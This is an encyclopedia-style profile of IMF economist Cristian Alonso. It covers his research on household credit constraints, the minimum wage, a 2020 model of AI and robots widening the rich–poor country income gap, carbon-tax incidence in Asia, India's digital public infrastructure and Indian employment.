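# Cristian Alonso, the IMF economist who modeled AI's effect on developing countries

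## Training, posts at the IMF and early research on household credit

Cristian Alonso is an economist at the Washington-based International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments short of foreign currency. Alonso has published on household borrowing, the minimum wage, artificial intelligence and the economies of Asia. The work on AI seems to have reached the widest audience. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Alonso, Berg and colleagues used a mathematical model to argue that better AI and robots could widen the income gap between rich and poor countries. The paper lists its five authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who led the project.

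The argument probably drew attention partly because it ran against a common hope. Policymakers in poor countries with young populations had expected their growing workforces to pick up factory jobs as China became richer. Economists at the IMF, which those governments regularly deal with, were warning that robots might take the jobs first. Three of the five economists, Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, made the case to general readers in December 2020 in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen Gap Between Rich & Poor Nations*, written for the news agency Inter Press Service. The same argument appeared on the IMF's blog as *How artificial intelligence could widen the gap between rich and poor nations* (2020), with a Japanese translation, and in the World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020). Alonso and colleagues published the journal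 version in the Journal of Monetary Economics in 2022.

### How the IMF divides its work

The IMF reviews the economies of most member countries every year in an Article IV consultation, named after the clause in the fund's founding treaty that provides for it. A footnote in the IMF's *Bhutan 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) describes the process. A staff team visits the country, collects economic and financial information and discusses policy with officials. Back at headquarters, the team writes a report for the Executive Board, through which member governments run the fund. The IMF publishes the report only if the country agrees.

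Five regional departments do most of this work, among them the Asia and Pacific Department and the Western Hemisphere Department. An economist there typically follows one or two countries closely and has to know something about each one's budget, central bank, banks and main exports. Other departments specialize by subject. The Research Department studies questions that involve many countries, and its economists contribute to the World Economic Outlook, the fund's regular global forecast. The Fiscal Affairs Department deals with taxes, public spending and government debt. It produces the Fiscal Monitor, a survey of public finances. According to the IMF, one of the department's deputy division chiefs coordinates the survey.

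Staff often move between these departments. For example, according to the IMF's profile of Jorge Alvarez, another of its economists, Alvarez covered Canada, Mexico and Colombia in the Western Hemisphere Department, worked in two divisions of the Research Department, and then took an outside assignment at a technical assistance center for Central America. Country teams also mix staff from different departments, and two of the four economists who visited Bhutan in late 2025 came from the Research Department. So a department name shows what someone mainly worked on at a given date, but little of what else they could work on.

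The AI paper was also a collaboration across departments. When Alonso and colleagues wrote a newspaper version of it, Alonso worked in Fiscal Affairs, Siddharth Kothari in the Asia and Pacific Department and Sidra Rehman in the Middle East and Central Asia Department.

They had first issued the research as an IMF working paper. IMF staff publish working papers under their own names to share research in progress, and the papers do not represent the IMF's official view. The IMF issues many of them, and the AI paper is number 184 for 2020. The World Economic Forum introduced the argument as "IMF research", which is accurate because IMF staff did the work, but readers could think the fund had adopted the conclusion. A country report has a different standing because staff write it for the Executive Board as part of the fund's formal dealings with a member.

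### The documented career

The place, year and subject of Alonso's doctorate are unconfirmed, as is the date Alonso joined the IMF. The earliest confirmed date is 2016, when Alonso was already working on a study of the minimum wage and household spending. In its acknowledgments, Alonso thanks the macroeconomist Greg Kaplan for advice throughout the project, as well as participants in a student workshop at Princeton University and in a 2016 Royal Economic Society symposium for junior researchers. Alonso was therefore an early-career researcher in 2016, but the Princeton workshop does not confirm where Alonso studied, since workshops of this kind also take visitors.

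In 2018, Alonso published a solo article on household credit, *Hard vs. soft financial constraints*, which compared two ways of modeling a credit crunch. Alonso is also listed as author of a 2019 paper on unpaid work and gender equality. A 2021 paper on value-added tax compliance in the Dominican Republic appears under the same name. Its subject would suit a Fiscal Affairs economist, but it could be the work of a namesake.

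Alonso's first post with a known date was in the Fiscal Affairs Department, in December 2020. By the spring of 2024 Alonso had moved to the Asia and Pacific Department. Alonso has also published research on carbon taxes, digital systems and jobs in that region. The IMF's *Bhutan 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024) lists Alonso in a team of four, under Enrique Flores Curiel, that visited the capital, Thimphu, from May 21 to June 4, 2024.

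The Bhutan mission illustrates what the job involves. A state-owned company had borrowed $539 million from the central bank, equal to 19 percent of the country's annual output, to set up a cryptocurrency mining business, and spent much of the money on imported machines. Tourism was recovering slowly from the pandemic, and many residents were leaving to study abroad. Bhutan's foreign currency reserves fell from $1,332 million in June 2021 to $505 million in October 2023, which threatened the fixed exchange rate. The team advised the government to narrow its budget deficit gradually, mostly by raising more revenue, and to introduce a planned goods and services tax. It also recommended tighter monetary policy to protect the exchange rate and more openness about the crypto operations. The staff signed the report as a team, so it is unclear which parts are Alonso's.

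That is the latest post on record. Alonso was not on the team that returned to Bhutan in October and November 2025, but IMF economists often change countries, so little can be inferred from this.

### Hard and soft borrowing limits

The 2018 article belongs to a line of research that followed the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Banks had cut lending and households had cut spending, and economists wanted to know how much of the fall in spending came from the cut in lending. Answering that requires a model of households that borrow, with a rule that limits their borrowing.

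Most researchers used a rule that Alonso calls a "hard constraint", under which households can borrow up to a fixed limit at the risk-free interest rate, the rate on a loan that is certain to be repaid. Alonso compared this with a "soft constraint", under which households can borrow as much as they like but pay an interest rate that depends on how much they owe. Alonso considers the soft constraint more realistic.

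The difference is easiest to see in a household's budget. In a simple textbook form (the notation is not Alonso's), what a household can spend in one period is

c = y − (1 + r)d + d′

where c is consumption, y is income, r is the interest rate, d is the debt the household brings into the period and d′ is the debt it carries out. A hard constraint puts a ceiling on d′ and leaves r alone. A soft constraint has no ceiling, but r climbs as debt grows. A credit crunch therefore enters the two models in different places. With a hard constraint, the ceiling on d′ drops. With a soft constraint, r goes up.

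A hypothetical household owes $10,000 at 5 percent a year and has an after-tax income of $7,500 a quarter. If it keeps its debt steady, it pays $125 in interest each quarter and spends the remaining $7,375.

Suppose the household's borrowing limit falls from $10,000 to $8,000, so it has to repay $2,000 at once. If it has no savings, its spending that quarter drops 27 percent, to $5,375. The next quarter, it can spend slightly more than it did before the limit fell, because it owes less.

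Suppose instead that limits stay the same but the interest rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. The household pays $300 more a year in interest, or $75 a quarter. If it makes no other change, its spending falls by 1 percent. It may well decide that debt has become too expensive and pay off the same $2,000, but it can spread the repayments over four years. They then come to $125 a quarter, and spending in the first quarter falls by less than 3 percent.

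| Illustration: first quarter after the crunch | Spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crunch | $7,375 | |
| Limit cut to $8,000, repay $2,000 at once | $5,375 | −27% |
| Rate raised to 8%, debt unchanged | $7,300 | −1% |
| Rate raised to 8%, repay $2,000 over four years | $7,175 | −3% |

The effect on the whole economy is harder to guess than the effect on one household. A lower borrowing limit forces immediate repayment only on people who owe more than the new limit. A neighbor who owes $6,000 has nothing to repay immediately, but can now borrow only $2,000 more in an emergency instead of $4,000, which is a reason to start saving. A higher interest rate gives every borrower some reason to pay down debt. Whether a few large cuts in spending add up to more than many small ones depends on how many households are close to the limit and how much they have saved.

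This is why Alonso worked with two whole model economies, both of a type that economists call "incomplete markets with heterogeneous agents". Households in these models cannot insure against every misfortune, such as losing a job, so they save in good times and borrow in bad ones. Because their luck differs, so do their savings and debts, and at any moment some households are comfortable while others are close to their borrowing limit. Alonso calibrated the two economies, which means he set their numerical values so that they resemble a real economy in chosen respects. He let them differ only in the type of borrowing constraint, so any difference between the results has to come from the constraint.

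Alonso then simulated an equivalent credit crunch in each economy. Consumption fell much further under the hard constraint. Alonso calls the drop "significantly more severe" in the abstract but gives no figure. The arithmetic above suggests this is probably because households with little savings can't avoid a lower borrowing limit, whereas they can still choose when to cut back if the interest rate rises instead.

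The comparison depends on how "equivalent" is defined, because a cut in a limit and a rise in an interest rate are measured in different units. The two could be matched by how much debt households eventually shed or by how much new lending falls in the first year, and these measures might not produce the same gap.

Real lenders also do some of both. A card company that lowers a customer's limit usually blocks new purchases and lets the customer pay off the existing balance over time, and a bank cannot normally call in a mortgage from someone who keeps up the payments. In these cases, the hard constraint makes a crunch look harsher than it is. But lenders also refuse some applicants at any interest rate, particularly in a crisis, and a model in which everyone can borrow at some rate omits them. The hard constraint is an extreme case of the soft one, with an interest rate that stays flat up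 to the limit and then becomes infinite. Loan data is needed to measure how steeply the rate climbs for actual borrowers.

Alonso concluded that the size of a credit crunch's effect depends largely on the modeling approach. Economists who assume a hard limit will tend to blame tight credit for more of the fall in spending during the Great Recession than those who assume a soft limit, who have to attribute more of it to other causes, such as lost jobs or falling house prices. Similarly, Alonso and colleagues wrote in the AI paper that their results "critically depend" on whether robots substitute for workers.

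Alonso also studied how people on tight budgets respond to having more money, using increases in the minimum wage. The study compared sales in 2,226 American counties whose minimum wages rose at different times between 2006 and 2014. The sales data came from checkout records at about 40,000 stores, mostly for groceries and drugstore goods. A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage increased sales by 0.6 percent, or 0.4 percent after allowing for higher prices. Most of the increase came in the first three months.

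These effects are large for a policy that directly affects a small share of workers, and they suggest that low-wage households spent most of the raise. Alonso thought this plausible partly because such households often cannot borrow as much as they would like, and partly because lenders may let them borrow more after a permanent raise. He also reported that sales changed somewhat in the quarters before the minimum wage went up, which weakens the evidence. Stores may have been preparing for higher costs, or the estimates may reflect the previous year's increase, since many states raised their minimum wage every year.

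## The 2020 model of AI and the gap between rich and poor countries

### From African jobs to a two-country model

The AI paper grew out of IMF research on jobs in Africa. Abdychev, Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *The Future of Work in Sub-Saharan Africa*, asked where the region would find work for a working-age population growing by about 20 million people a year. Since 2000 it had added about 9 million jobs a year, 6 million of them self-employment. Kothari and Rehman were also among the ten authors. Axel Schimmelpfennig led the study, according to an IMF podcast of the same title (2018).

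The team built a small model of a rich region trading with a poor one to see how new technology might affect Africa. The IMF published early results in its October 2018 outlook for Africa, which the Washington think tank Brookings summarized in its *Figure of the week* column. The 2020 paper uses a later version of this model.

The team built the 2020 model by adding a poor country to an earlier model of a single country. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), which presented the earlier model, Berg, Buffie and Zanna treated robots as a separate kind of capital that can do workers' jobs. They found that automation raises both output and inequality.

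Andrew Berg, of the IMF's Institute for Capacity Development, and Chris Papageorgiou, of the Research Department, then joined Alonso, Kothari and Rehman for the 2020 paper. Its cover lists the African and Research departments, so Alonso, Kothari and Rehman may have done much of the work in the African Department before moving to the posts they held by December 2020.

The UK's Department for International Development helped pay for the research, and the UK government lists the paper by Alonso and colleagues under a programme called "Macroeconomics in Low-income countries". The department and the IMF set up this partnership in 2012 because governments, central banks and universities in poor countries could afford little research of their own. Berg helped found the partnership, which had produced 122 IMF working papers by March 2020, according to *Macroeconomic Research in Low-Income Countries*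 (Ahir, Coppo and colleagues, 2021). That review covers debt, monetary policy, gender, inequality and economic diversification, but has no chapter on AI.

### Two countries and three inputs

The two countries in the model have equally large workforces and can buy the same robots. They differ only in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. It covers everything, including courts and roads, that makes the same worker with the same machine more productive in one country than in another.

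Alonso and colleagues chose the productivity gap so that output per person is 15 times higher in the rich country than in the poor one, as it is in the United States compared with low-income countries. A productivity gap of about five to one was enough, because low productivity also makes investment less rewarding. Workers in the poor country therefore have less equipment, which widens the income gap further.

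Firms use three inputs. Labor and robots do the same kind of work, and "robots" here means any capital that can do workers' jobs, including AI software. Traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, makes both workers and robots more productive. The production function combines labor and robots first and then adds traditional capital:

Y = A · K^α · [ f^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) · (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^((1−α)σ/(σ−1))

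Y is output, A total factor productivity, K traditional capital, L labor and Z robots. The number b is the productivity of robots, f is the weight of labor (written e in the paper), and α, traditional capital's share of income, is 35 percent.

Most of the argument depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between workers and robots, which measures how much firms shift from one to the other when their relative price changes. If σ is 3 and the cost of workers rises 1 percent relative to robots, firms use about 3 percent more robots per worker. Alonso and his colleagues tried values from 1 to 3, partly because a rough comparison of wages and factory robots across countries suggested a value between 1.5 and 3.

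They then doubled b in both countries over four years to represent the AI revolution. The doubling is an assumption carried over from the one-country model, not a forecast. Both countries get the better robots at the same time, so the divergence, a widening gap in income per person, does not come from slow adoption. In practice the poor country would probably adopt them more slowly, and Che, Xin and Yoshida later modeled that case in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026).

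### Why expensive workers attract robots

Firms add workers and robots until the last dollar they spend on each brings in the same extra output. With the production function above, this means that

w/r = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) · b^(−(σ−1)/σ) · (Z/L)^(1/σ)

where w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of a robot. The right-hand side is the extra output from one more worker divided by the extra output from one more robot. Raising both sides to the power σ and rearranging gives the number of robots per worker:

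Z/L = ((1−f)/f) · b^(σ−1) · (w/r)^σ

Robots cost the same in both countries because investors can move money to wherever it earns more. Of the terms that determine the number of robots per worker, only wages differ between the countries, so the country with higher wages has more robots per worker.

Whether robots also take a larger share of its spending depends on σ. Multiplying both sides by r/w gives spending on robots relative to spending on wages, which rises with (w/r)^(σ−1). Suppose wages are four times higher in the rich country. These numbers are an illustration and not the paper's calibration:

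| Elasticity σ | Robots per worker, rich country relative to poor | Robot spending relative to wages, rich country relative to poor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 4 times | equal |
| 0.5 | 2 times | half |

With σ at 0.5, firms in the rich country cannot easily replace their expensive workers, so wages take up more of the budget even though each worker has more robots. With σ at 2.5, firms replace workers so readily that robots take up much more of the budget.

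In the actual model, wages in the rich country are about 14 times those in the poor one. Abdychev and colleagues set σ at 2 for the case where robots and workers are substitutes, and reported that the rich country then has almost 200 times as many robots per worker. With σ at 3, the formula gives about 2,800 times as many. By assumption, robots earn 4 percent of all income in the rich country. They earn only about 0.02 percent in the poor one.

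### How far the rich country pulls ahead

This starting position produces the first channel of divergence, which Alonso and colleagues call "share-in-production". Better robots help most where robots already do a lot of the work. They also make it worthwhile to invest in more robots and in the traditional capital that goes with them.

With σ at 3, the rich country's output per person ends up 39 percent higher in the long run, according to Alonso and colleagues. Solving their equations with their settings reproduces that number and gives the others in this table:

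| Elasticity σ | Long-run gain in output, rich country | Long-run gain in output, poor country | Output gap afterwards (15 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 15 |
| 2 | 15% | 1% | 17 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.1% | 21 |

The poor country gains almost nothing here, so it falls behind the rich one without losing anything in absolute terms. Wages eventually rise in both countries, by about 12 percent in the rich one when σ is 3. Output in the rich country rises much more than wages, so labor's share of income drops from 61 to about 49 percent. Inequality also rises more in the rich country than in the poor one.

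The model's results depend on the range of σ as much as on the equations. In the 2018 version, the economists also tried a σ of 0.8, which makes robots and workers complements, and found that the poor region gained more than the rich one and began to catch up. The 2020 range starts at 1, where both regions gain equally, so the model could not show the poor region catching up. Alonso and colleagues acknowledged this dependence and noted that the divergence disappears when σ is 1.

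The size of the effect also depends heavily on the assumption that robot productivity doubles. If it tripled instead, the same equations with σ at 3 would roughly triple the rich country's output, while the poor country would gain less than half a percent. If it rose more than about fourfold, the rich country would have no stable long-run level of output, because robots could keep expanding production with hardly any workers. The direction of the result is therefore much more reliable than the 39 percent figure.

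### Savings leave the poor country

The table compares the economies before the change and decades later. In between, the poor country can go through a bad period. More productive robots earn high returns, mostly in the rich country, and savers in the poor country can invest there. The resulting "uphill" flow of capital, from poor to rich, is the second channel.

With σ at 3, traditional capital in the poor country shrinks for an extended period, and output temporarily falls below its starting level. Wages fall at first in both countries as firms switch to robots, but they fall further and for longer in the poor country because the capital that would have raised them again is abroad. Consumption also drops in both countries in the first years because households invest more of their income.

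The poor country's savers come to own claims on the rich country's robots, and the interest lets the poor country consume more than it produces in the long run. The gap in consumption therefore widens less than the gap in output.

Alonso and colleagues also ran the model without cross-border investment. The poor country then avoids most of the disruption but also loses almost all the long-run gain in consumption. A government that blocked outflows to protect wages would give up this gain.

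It is harder to tell from this model who receives the interest, because each country has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work. The household whose wages fall therefore also collects the interest. In an actual poor country, the people with savings to invest abroad are mostly different from those whose wages fall. Alonso and colleagues found that labor's share of the poor country's national income, which includes earnings from abroad, drops substantially, and noted that inequality might rise there too.

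The model also assumes that neither country owes the other anything at the start. Many poor countries are borrowers, and for them the same flow of capital to rich countries would probably mean less foreign investment and more expensive loans, rather than growing foreign assets.

### When robots replace only unskilled workers

In the model so far, every worker competes with robots. Alonso and colleagues next divided workers into skilled and unskilled, and let robots replace only the unskilled. They defined skilled workers as those with more than a secondary education, who made up 30 percent of the workforce in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one.

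The rich country still pulls ahead, but by less. Its long-run gain with σ at 3 falls from 39 to about 23 percent. Robots now need to work alongside skilled workers, whose supply is fixed, so skilled wages rise in line with output per person and investing in robots becomes less attractive. Unskilled wages can fall permanently, and solving the equations for the rich country gives a drop of about 5 percent. The fall is smaller in the poor country, which installs fewer robots.

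The third channel appears when the countries also make different goods. Alonso and colleagues added a second good, so that one relies more on skilled labor and the other more on unskilled labor. The poor country makes only the good that relies more on unskilled labor. Software and T-shirts would be real-world examples of the two goods.

Robots lower the wages of unskilled workers, which lowers the price of T-shirts. The poor country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, get worse, so it has to sell more shirts to buy the same software. Lower prices also discourage investment in shirt factories, and the poor country has too few robots to get much of the benefit that would offset this. The rich country, which has many robots, makes more shirts than before.

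If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the poor country's output falls in absolute terms and stays lower. This does not happen in any other version of the model. Alonso and colleagues kept the result in the 2022 journal version, again on the condition that robots replace only unskilled labor.

That condition is the weak point because, as they acknowledge in a footnote to the working paper, the price effect reverses if robots replace skilled workers instead. The goods that rich countries specialize in would then become cheaper, and the poor country would pay less for its imports.

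The 2018 study by Abdychev and colleagues had already shown how hard it was to know which workers machines would replace. It used two published ratings of occupations to measure how exposed each country's exports were to automation. Poor countries' exports looked more vulnerable under Frey and Osborne's rating, which emphasized routine work. The rating by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock emphasized machine learning, which is more likely to replace nonroutine mental work, so it made rich countries' exports look more vulnerable. The two ratings gave similar results for a few industries. Both rated clothing and textiles as easy to automate, which is bad news for countries hoping to industrialize through garment exports.

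Alonso and colleagues left out several other forces. Factories teach workers and managers skills that help a country move on to more advanced products, so losing factories may do more damage than the model predicts. But new technology can also let poor countries skip expensive steps, just as mobile phones let them skip landlines. The model also assumes that people can't migrate, but the gap would narrow if unskilled workers moved to rich countries.

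### The advice to developing countries

In the December 2020 article for general readers, Alonso and colleagues told developing countries to raise productivity and skills "more urgently than ever before". They added that this was easier said than done and that there was "no silver bullet".

The model strongly supports the advice on productivity. A 10 percent rise in the poor country's total factor productivity increases its long-run output by about 16 percent, because firms respond by investing more. Doubling the productivity of robots adds 0.1 percent when σ is 3. Better roads, schools and courts would be worth pursuing even without AI, but Alonso and colleagues argued that AI increases the gains because a more productive country also attracts more robots.

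Abdychev and colleagues had estimated how much productivity growth sub-Saharan Africa would need to start catching up with rich countries, assuming that robots substitute for workers. Productivity had grown by 0.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2014, and at that rate the region would fall further behind. At 3 percent a year it would start to catch up, and could halve the income gap in two decades. To reach 3 percent, they assumed gains from trade reform twice as large as an earlier estimate, and added 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year from moving labor and capital to more productive firms, though few governments could count on achieving both.

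The advice on skills depends more on the model's assumptions, because it comes from the version in which robots replace unskilled workers and help skilled ones. If AI also replaces people with degrees, more education would still raise productivity but would protect workers less.

The economists ended the article with a warning about young populations. In the working paper, they had applied this warning to Africa, which they expected to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labor force by 2030. In the article, they extended it to developing countries in general and wrote that "robots may steal" the jobs expected from China.

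This goes somewhat further than the model, in which wages fall until everyone has work, so robots make workers poorer but not jobless. In countries where most people cannot afford to be unemployed, lower earnings may be the more realistic outcome. The article also reported the temporary fall in output but left out the later gain in consumption, which comes from the income the poor country eventually earns on its investments abroad.

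## Research on carbon taxes, digital systems and jobs in Asia

After the AI paper, Alonso co-wrote three IMF working papers on carbon taxes in Asia, India's digital systems and Indian employment. They rely mainly on surveys and official statistics, and none is presented as a continuation of the AI project. The carbon-tax paper does not discuss AI, and the two on India mention it only in passing, for example as a subject of training courses.

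### Who would pay for a carbon tax

A carbon tax is a charge for burning coal, oil and gas, based on their carbon content. Many economists consider it an efficient way to slow climate change, but governments have hesitated, partly because people believe it hurts the poor most. In *The Distributional Impact of a Carbon Tax in Asia and the Pacific*, Alonso and Kilpatrick (2022) tested this belief for a region that produced 49 percent of the world's emissions from burning fuel in 2019. The two economists had both worked on *Fiscal Policies to Address Climate Change in Asia and the Pacific* (Dabla-Norris, Daniel and colleagues, 2021), which applied an earlier version of the method to five countries.

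They assumed a tax of $50 per ton and used an IMF tool to predict how much it would raise the price of each fuel. Tables of what industries buy from one another then showed how expensive energy would raise other prices, assuming that firms pass on the full cost. Household surveys showed who buys what. A household's loss, as a share of its spending, is

loss = Σ ρ · ω · (1 − ρε/2)

where, for each good, ρ is the price increase, ω is the good's share of the household's budget, and ε is the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price rises 1 percent. For energy, ε is 0.25. In India, for example, the tax would raise the price of electricity by 20.5 percent, so a household that spends 5 percent of its budget on electricity would lose about 1 percent of its consumption that way.

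Adding up all goods gives very different results across countries:

| $50 carbon tax | Loss from higher prices, poorest fifth | Loss from higher prices, richest fifth | Share of tax revenue needed to compensate the poorest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 11.2% | 7.8% | 24% |
| Indonesia | 7.5% | 6.8% | 23% |
| China | 3.6% | 3.1% | about 15% |
| India | 3.2% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Philippines | 1.9% | 2.0% | 17% |
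| Myanmar | 1.1% | 1.3% | about 15% |

Mongolia depends so heavily on coal that a carbon tax would more than quadruple the price of its electricity. Losses tend to be highest in middle-income countries like Mongolia, because many households in poorer countries have no electricity connection and households in richer ones spend a smaller share of their budgets on utilities.

A carbon tax would hurt the poorest fifth more than the richest fifth in Mongolia, Indonesia and China. In the other three countries, the richest fifth would lose slightly more, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. In the Philippines, the poorest fifth would lose more if the tax were $25. The Indian survey dates from 2011–12, when about a fifth of the population had no electricity. After adjusting for the connections made since then, Alonso and Kilpatrick estimate a loss of 3.4 percent for the poorest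 fifth and 3.5 percent for the richest.

They also estimated the wages that energy workers would lose as people bought less energy. Fewer than 5 percent of households would lose wages in this way, but their average loss would equal 20 percent of their consumption in Mongolia and 11 percent in India.

The tax would raise revenue equal to about 2.5 percent of annual output in India and 4.5 percent in Mongolia. As the table shows, less than a quarter of it would be enough to compensate the poorest 40 percent of households, but only on average. Governments in these countries often can't observe incomes, so Alonso and Kilpatrick assumed that officials would pick recipients by visible signs of poverty, such as the type of house. In India, this method misses 24 percent of the households it is meant for, and they would pay the higher prices without receiving any compensation.

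Paying every household the same amount avoids this problem but costs more. India could leave half of its households no worse off by spending about a quarter of the revenue, while Indonesia and Mongolia would need almost all of it.

Alonso and Kilpatrick consider their estimates of household losses an upper bound, since firms may absorb some of the cost and cleaner air would improve health. That is probably right for most households, but they also left out the cost of running the payments and possible job losses in other carbon-heavy industries, such as metals. The surveys are another weakness, as India's captures only 44 percent of the consumption in the national accounts. Scaling up the spending to match makes compensation more expensive, but protecting the poorest half of households would still take less than half of the revenue in every country they tested.

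### India's digital public infrastructure

Paying millions of poor households is easier if a government can identify them and reach their bank accounts. India has built systems for this, known as India Stack, which Alonso, Bhojwani and colleagues (2023) described in *Stacking up the Benefits*. India Stack is an example of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and firms build services.

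The identity layer is based on Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. Enrolling more than a billion people cost the government about $1 per person. The payment layer includes the Aadhaar Payment Bridge, which carries government benefits, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant payment network that people mostly use to pay each other and shops. The data layer includes DigiLocker, which gives people digital copies of their official documents, and the Account Aggregator, which lets them share their financial records with a lender.

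Each system does one job, and private firms can combine them. A lender can identify a new customer through Aadhaar, check the customer's finances through the Account Aggregator and collect repayments through UPI.

A welfare payment takes the following route:

1. The agency that runs a welfare program decides who is eligible, using its own records, and sends the list to the government's financial management system.
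2. That system asks each recipient's bank to confirm the account, using either the account number or the Aadhaar number.
3. The payment goes through the central bank's clearing house if it uses an account number, or through the National Payments Corporation of India if it uses Aadhaar. About 54 percent of payments take the Aadhaar route.
4. The money arrives in the recipient's account without passing through local officials or dealers.

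The checks can detect duplicate claims and claims for people who do not exist, but they cannot show whether a real person is poor enough to qualify, because the payment system has no data on income.

#### Savings

India's finance ministry estimated that 36 percent of spending on subsidized food in 2012 never reached the intended households. Some went to invented recipients, and dealers diverted some of the grain. The government later estimated that direct payments and other reforms had saved a total of 2.23 trillion rupees over several years to March 2021, equal to 1.1 percent of one year's output. Nearly four fifths of the savings came from food and cooking gas.

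Alonso and colleagues wrote that direct payments "undoubtedly" saved money, but that it is hard to separate their effect from other changes. Oil prices fell at the same time as the government changed the gas subsidy, and another program was already removing invalid gas connections. The estimated savings may also include benefits lost by genuine recipients whom officials struck off the lists by mistake.

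Evidence from the pandemic is more direct because it comes from counting who received help. According to World Bank figures, about 87 percent of poor households got at least one benefit in the first months. Much of this was food, and only about 46 percent received cash. Aid also went to 76 percent of other households, so it was not narrowly targeted.

#### Access to finance

About one in three people had a bank account in 2011, and about 80 percent of adults had one by 2017. The share of women with an account rose from 26 to 77 percent. These figures come from surveys, so the increase itself is fairly certain.

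It is less clear how much of the rise in bank account ownership came from India Stack. Alonso and colleagues cite an estimate that India would otherwise have needed 47 years to get 80 percent of adults into the banking system. The estimate assumes that account ownership would have grown only as fast as rising incomes usually allow, so it also includes the effects of India's other policies. In 2014, for example, the government began a campaign to open basic bank accounts, and people had opened 462.5 million of them by August 2022.

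Aadhaar probably helped by making new customers cheaper to serve. By one estimate, an identity check costs 6 cents with Aadhaar, compared with $12 before. But many people with accounts don't use the new systems much, and only 35 percent of people aged 15 and over had made or received a digital payment.

#### Risks

Many Indians still can't use these services on their own. Only 14.9 percent of rural households had internet access, compared with 42 percent in cities, and 8.5 percent of rural women knew how to use the internet. The government has responded with training, public access points and a version of UPI for basic phones.

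Others lose benefits because the technology fails, for instance when a scanner can't read a fingerprint or the connection drops. In a 2019 survey, 2.5 percent of respondents said that problems with Aadhaar had excluded them from a welfare service. In a population of a billion, that would be about 25 million people. Alonso and colleagues recommended alternatives such as passwords for these cases.

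They also warned about privacy. Data breaches reportedly affected more than 80 million Indian users in 2021, and in March 2023 India still had no comprehensive data protection law. Critics of a draft law said it gave government agencies too many exemptions.

### India's shift out of agriculture

*Advancing India's Structural Transformation and Catch-up to the Technology Frontier* (Alonso and MacDonald, 2024), the latest of Alonso's papers with confirmed authorship, examines how India can find better jobs for its growing population. Agriculture's share of Indian output fell from over 40 percent in 1980 to 15 percent in 2019, but it still employed 42 percent of workers. Alonso and MacDonald measured how far each industry had caught up with richer countries and estimated how many jobs India would need. Siddharth Kothari, a coauthor of the AI paper, commented on the research, but Alonso and MacDonald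 don't cite the AI paper.

#### Distance from the frontier

Their main measure is labor productivity, the value an industry adds per worker, in dollars at 2011 prices. They compared 24 Indian industries with the same industries in up to 30 advanced economies from 1995 to 2019. The "frontier" for an industry in a given year is the productivity level that only about a tenth of the advanced economies exceed (the 90th percentile).

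Indian agricultural productivity rose from 2.3 percent of the frontier to only 2.9 percent. Productivity in business services rose from 9 to 18 percent, and the sector added about 13 million jobs. But most new jobs were in other sectors. Construction added 46 million and trade 33 million, and both made little progress toward the frontier. Manufacturing added 15 million, and machinery makers fell further behind the frontier.

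Dollar figures understate the productivity of Indian farming because prices are lower in India. After adjusting for this, Alonso and MacDonald found that an Indian farm worker produces about 12 percent as much as one in the median advanced economy, and still less than half as much as one in the median emerging market. Agriculture also made little or no progress on their other measures, so the conclusion that it lags seems solid.

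They also looked for individual firms at the frontier, using a global database of companies with more than 20 employees. Of 2,071 Indian firms, 126 (about 6 percent) had higher sales per employee than 95 percent of foreign firms in their industry. By definition, about 5 percent of foreign firms meet the same threshold. The result is less remarkable than it would be in a typical sample, because this one contains mostly medium and large companies and no informal ones. Sales are also a poor measure of productivity for firms with expensive materials, such as the jewelers among the strongest performers.

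#### How many jobs India needs

Alonso and MacDonald estimated that India needs to create between 143 and 324 million jobs by 2050. They started from a United Nations projection that the population aged 15 and over will grow from just over 1 billion in 2022 to 1.337 billion in 2050, and assumed that unemployment stays at 5.7 percent.

The range depends on labor force participation, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. At the low end, participation stays at its 2022 level of 53 percent. At the high end, it rises to 60 percent, its level in 2005 and roughly the average for large emerging economies.

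| Jobs needed (millions) | 53% participation | 60% participation |
|---|---|---|
| Already missing in 2022 | 0 | 80 |
| By 2030 | 60 | 148 |
| From 2030 to 2050 | 83 | 96 |
| Total | 143 | 324 |

The upper total of 324 million jobs appears to count 80 million twice, because the 148 million needed by 2030 seem to include the 80 million already missing in 2022. Counting those once gives about 244 million, or 9 million a year. India had about 523 million workers in 2022, so 324 million more would make 847 million, or 63 percent of everyone aged 15 and over in 2050. That is impossible if only 60 percent are in the labor force.

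India created about 12 million jobs a year between 2012 and 2023, so reaching even the published upper figure would not require faster job creation. Job quality is the bigger worry. Neither total includes better jobs for people who work fewer hours than they want, or new jobs for people leaving farms.

#### The gain from moving workers

Alonso and MacDonald estimated how much faster India's economy would grow if 5 percent of its workforce, about 26 million people, left agriculture. They based the estimate on the relationship between employment and output in each sector from 2010 to 2019. Annual growth of 6.2 percent would rise by about 0.2 percentage points if the workers went into construction and services, and by about 0.5 points if they went into manufacturing.

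The calculation assumes that everyone who leaves farming finds another job and that machines replace their labor, so farm output does not fall. The authors call some of their assumptions "probably unrealistic". The manufacturing case looks especially optimistic, since factories would have to absorb far more people than the 15 million they added in 24 years. The calculation also includes no timetable for the move, and the extra growth would last only while workers were changing sectors.

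Alonso and MacDonald reject the choice between promoting manufacturing and promoting services as a "false dilemma". They recommend reforms that would help both:

- **Education and training.** Only 61 percent of Indians aged 25 and over have completed primary school, compared with 71 percent in countries at a similar income level. Better skills were also part of Alonso's advice in 2020.
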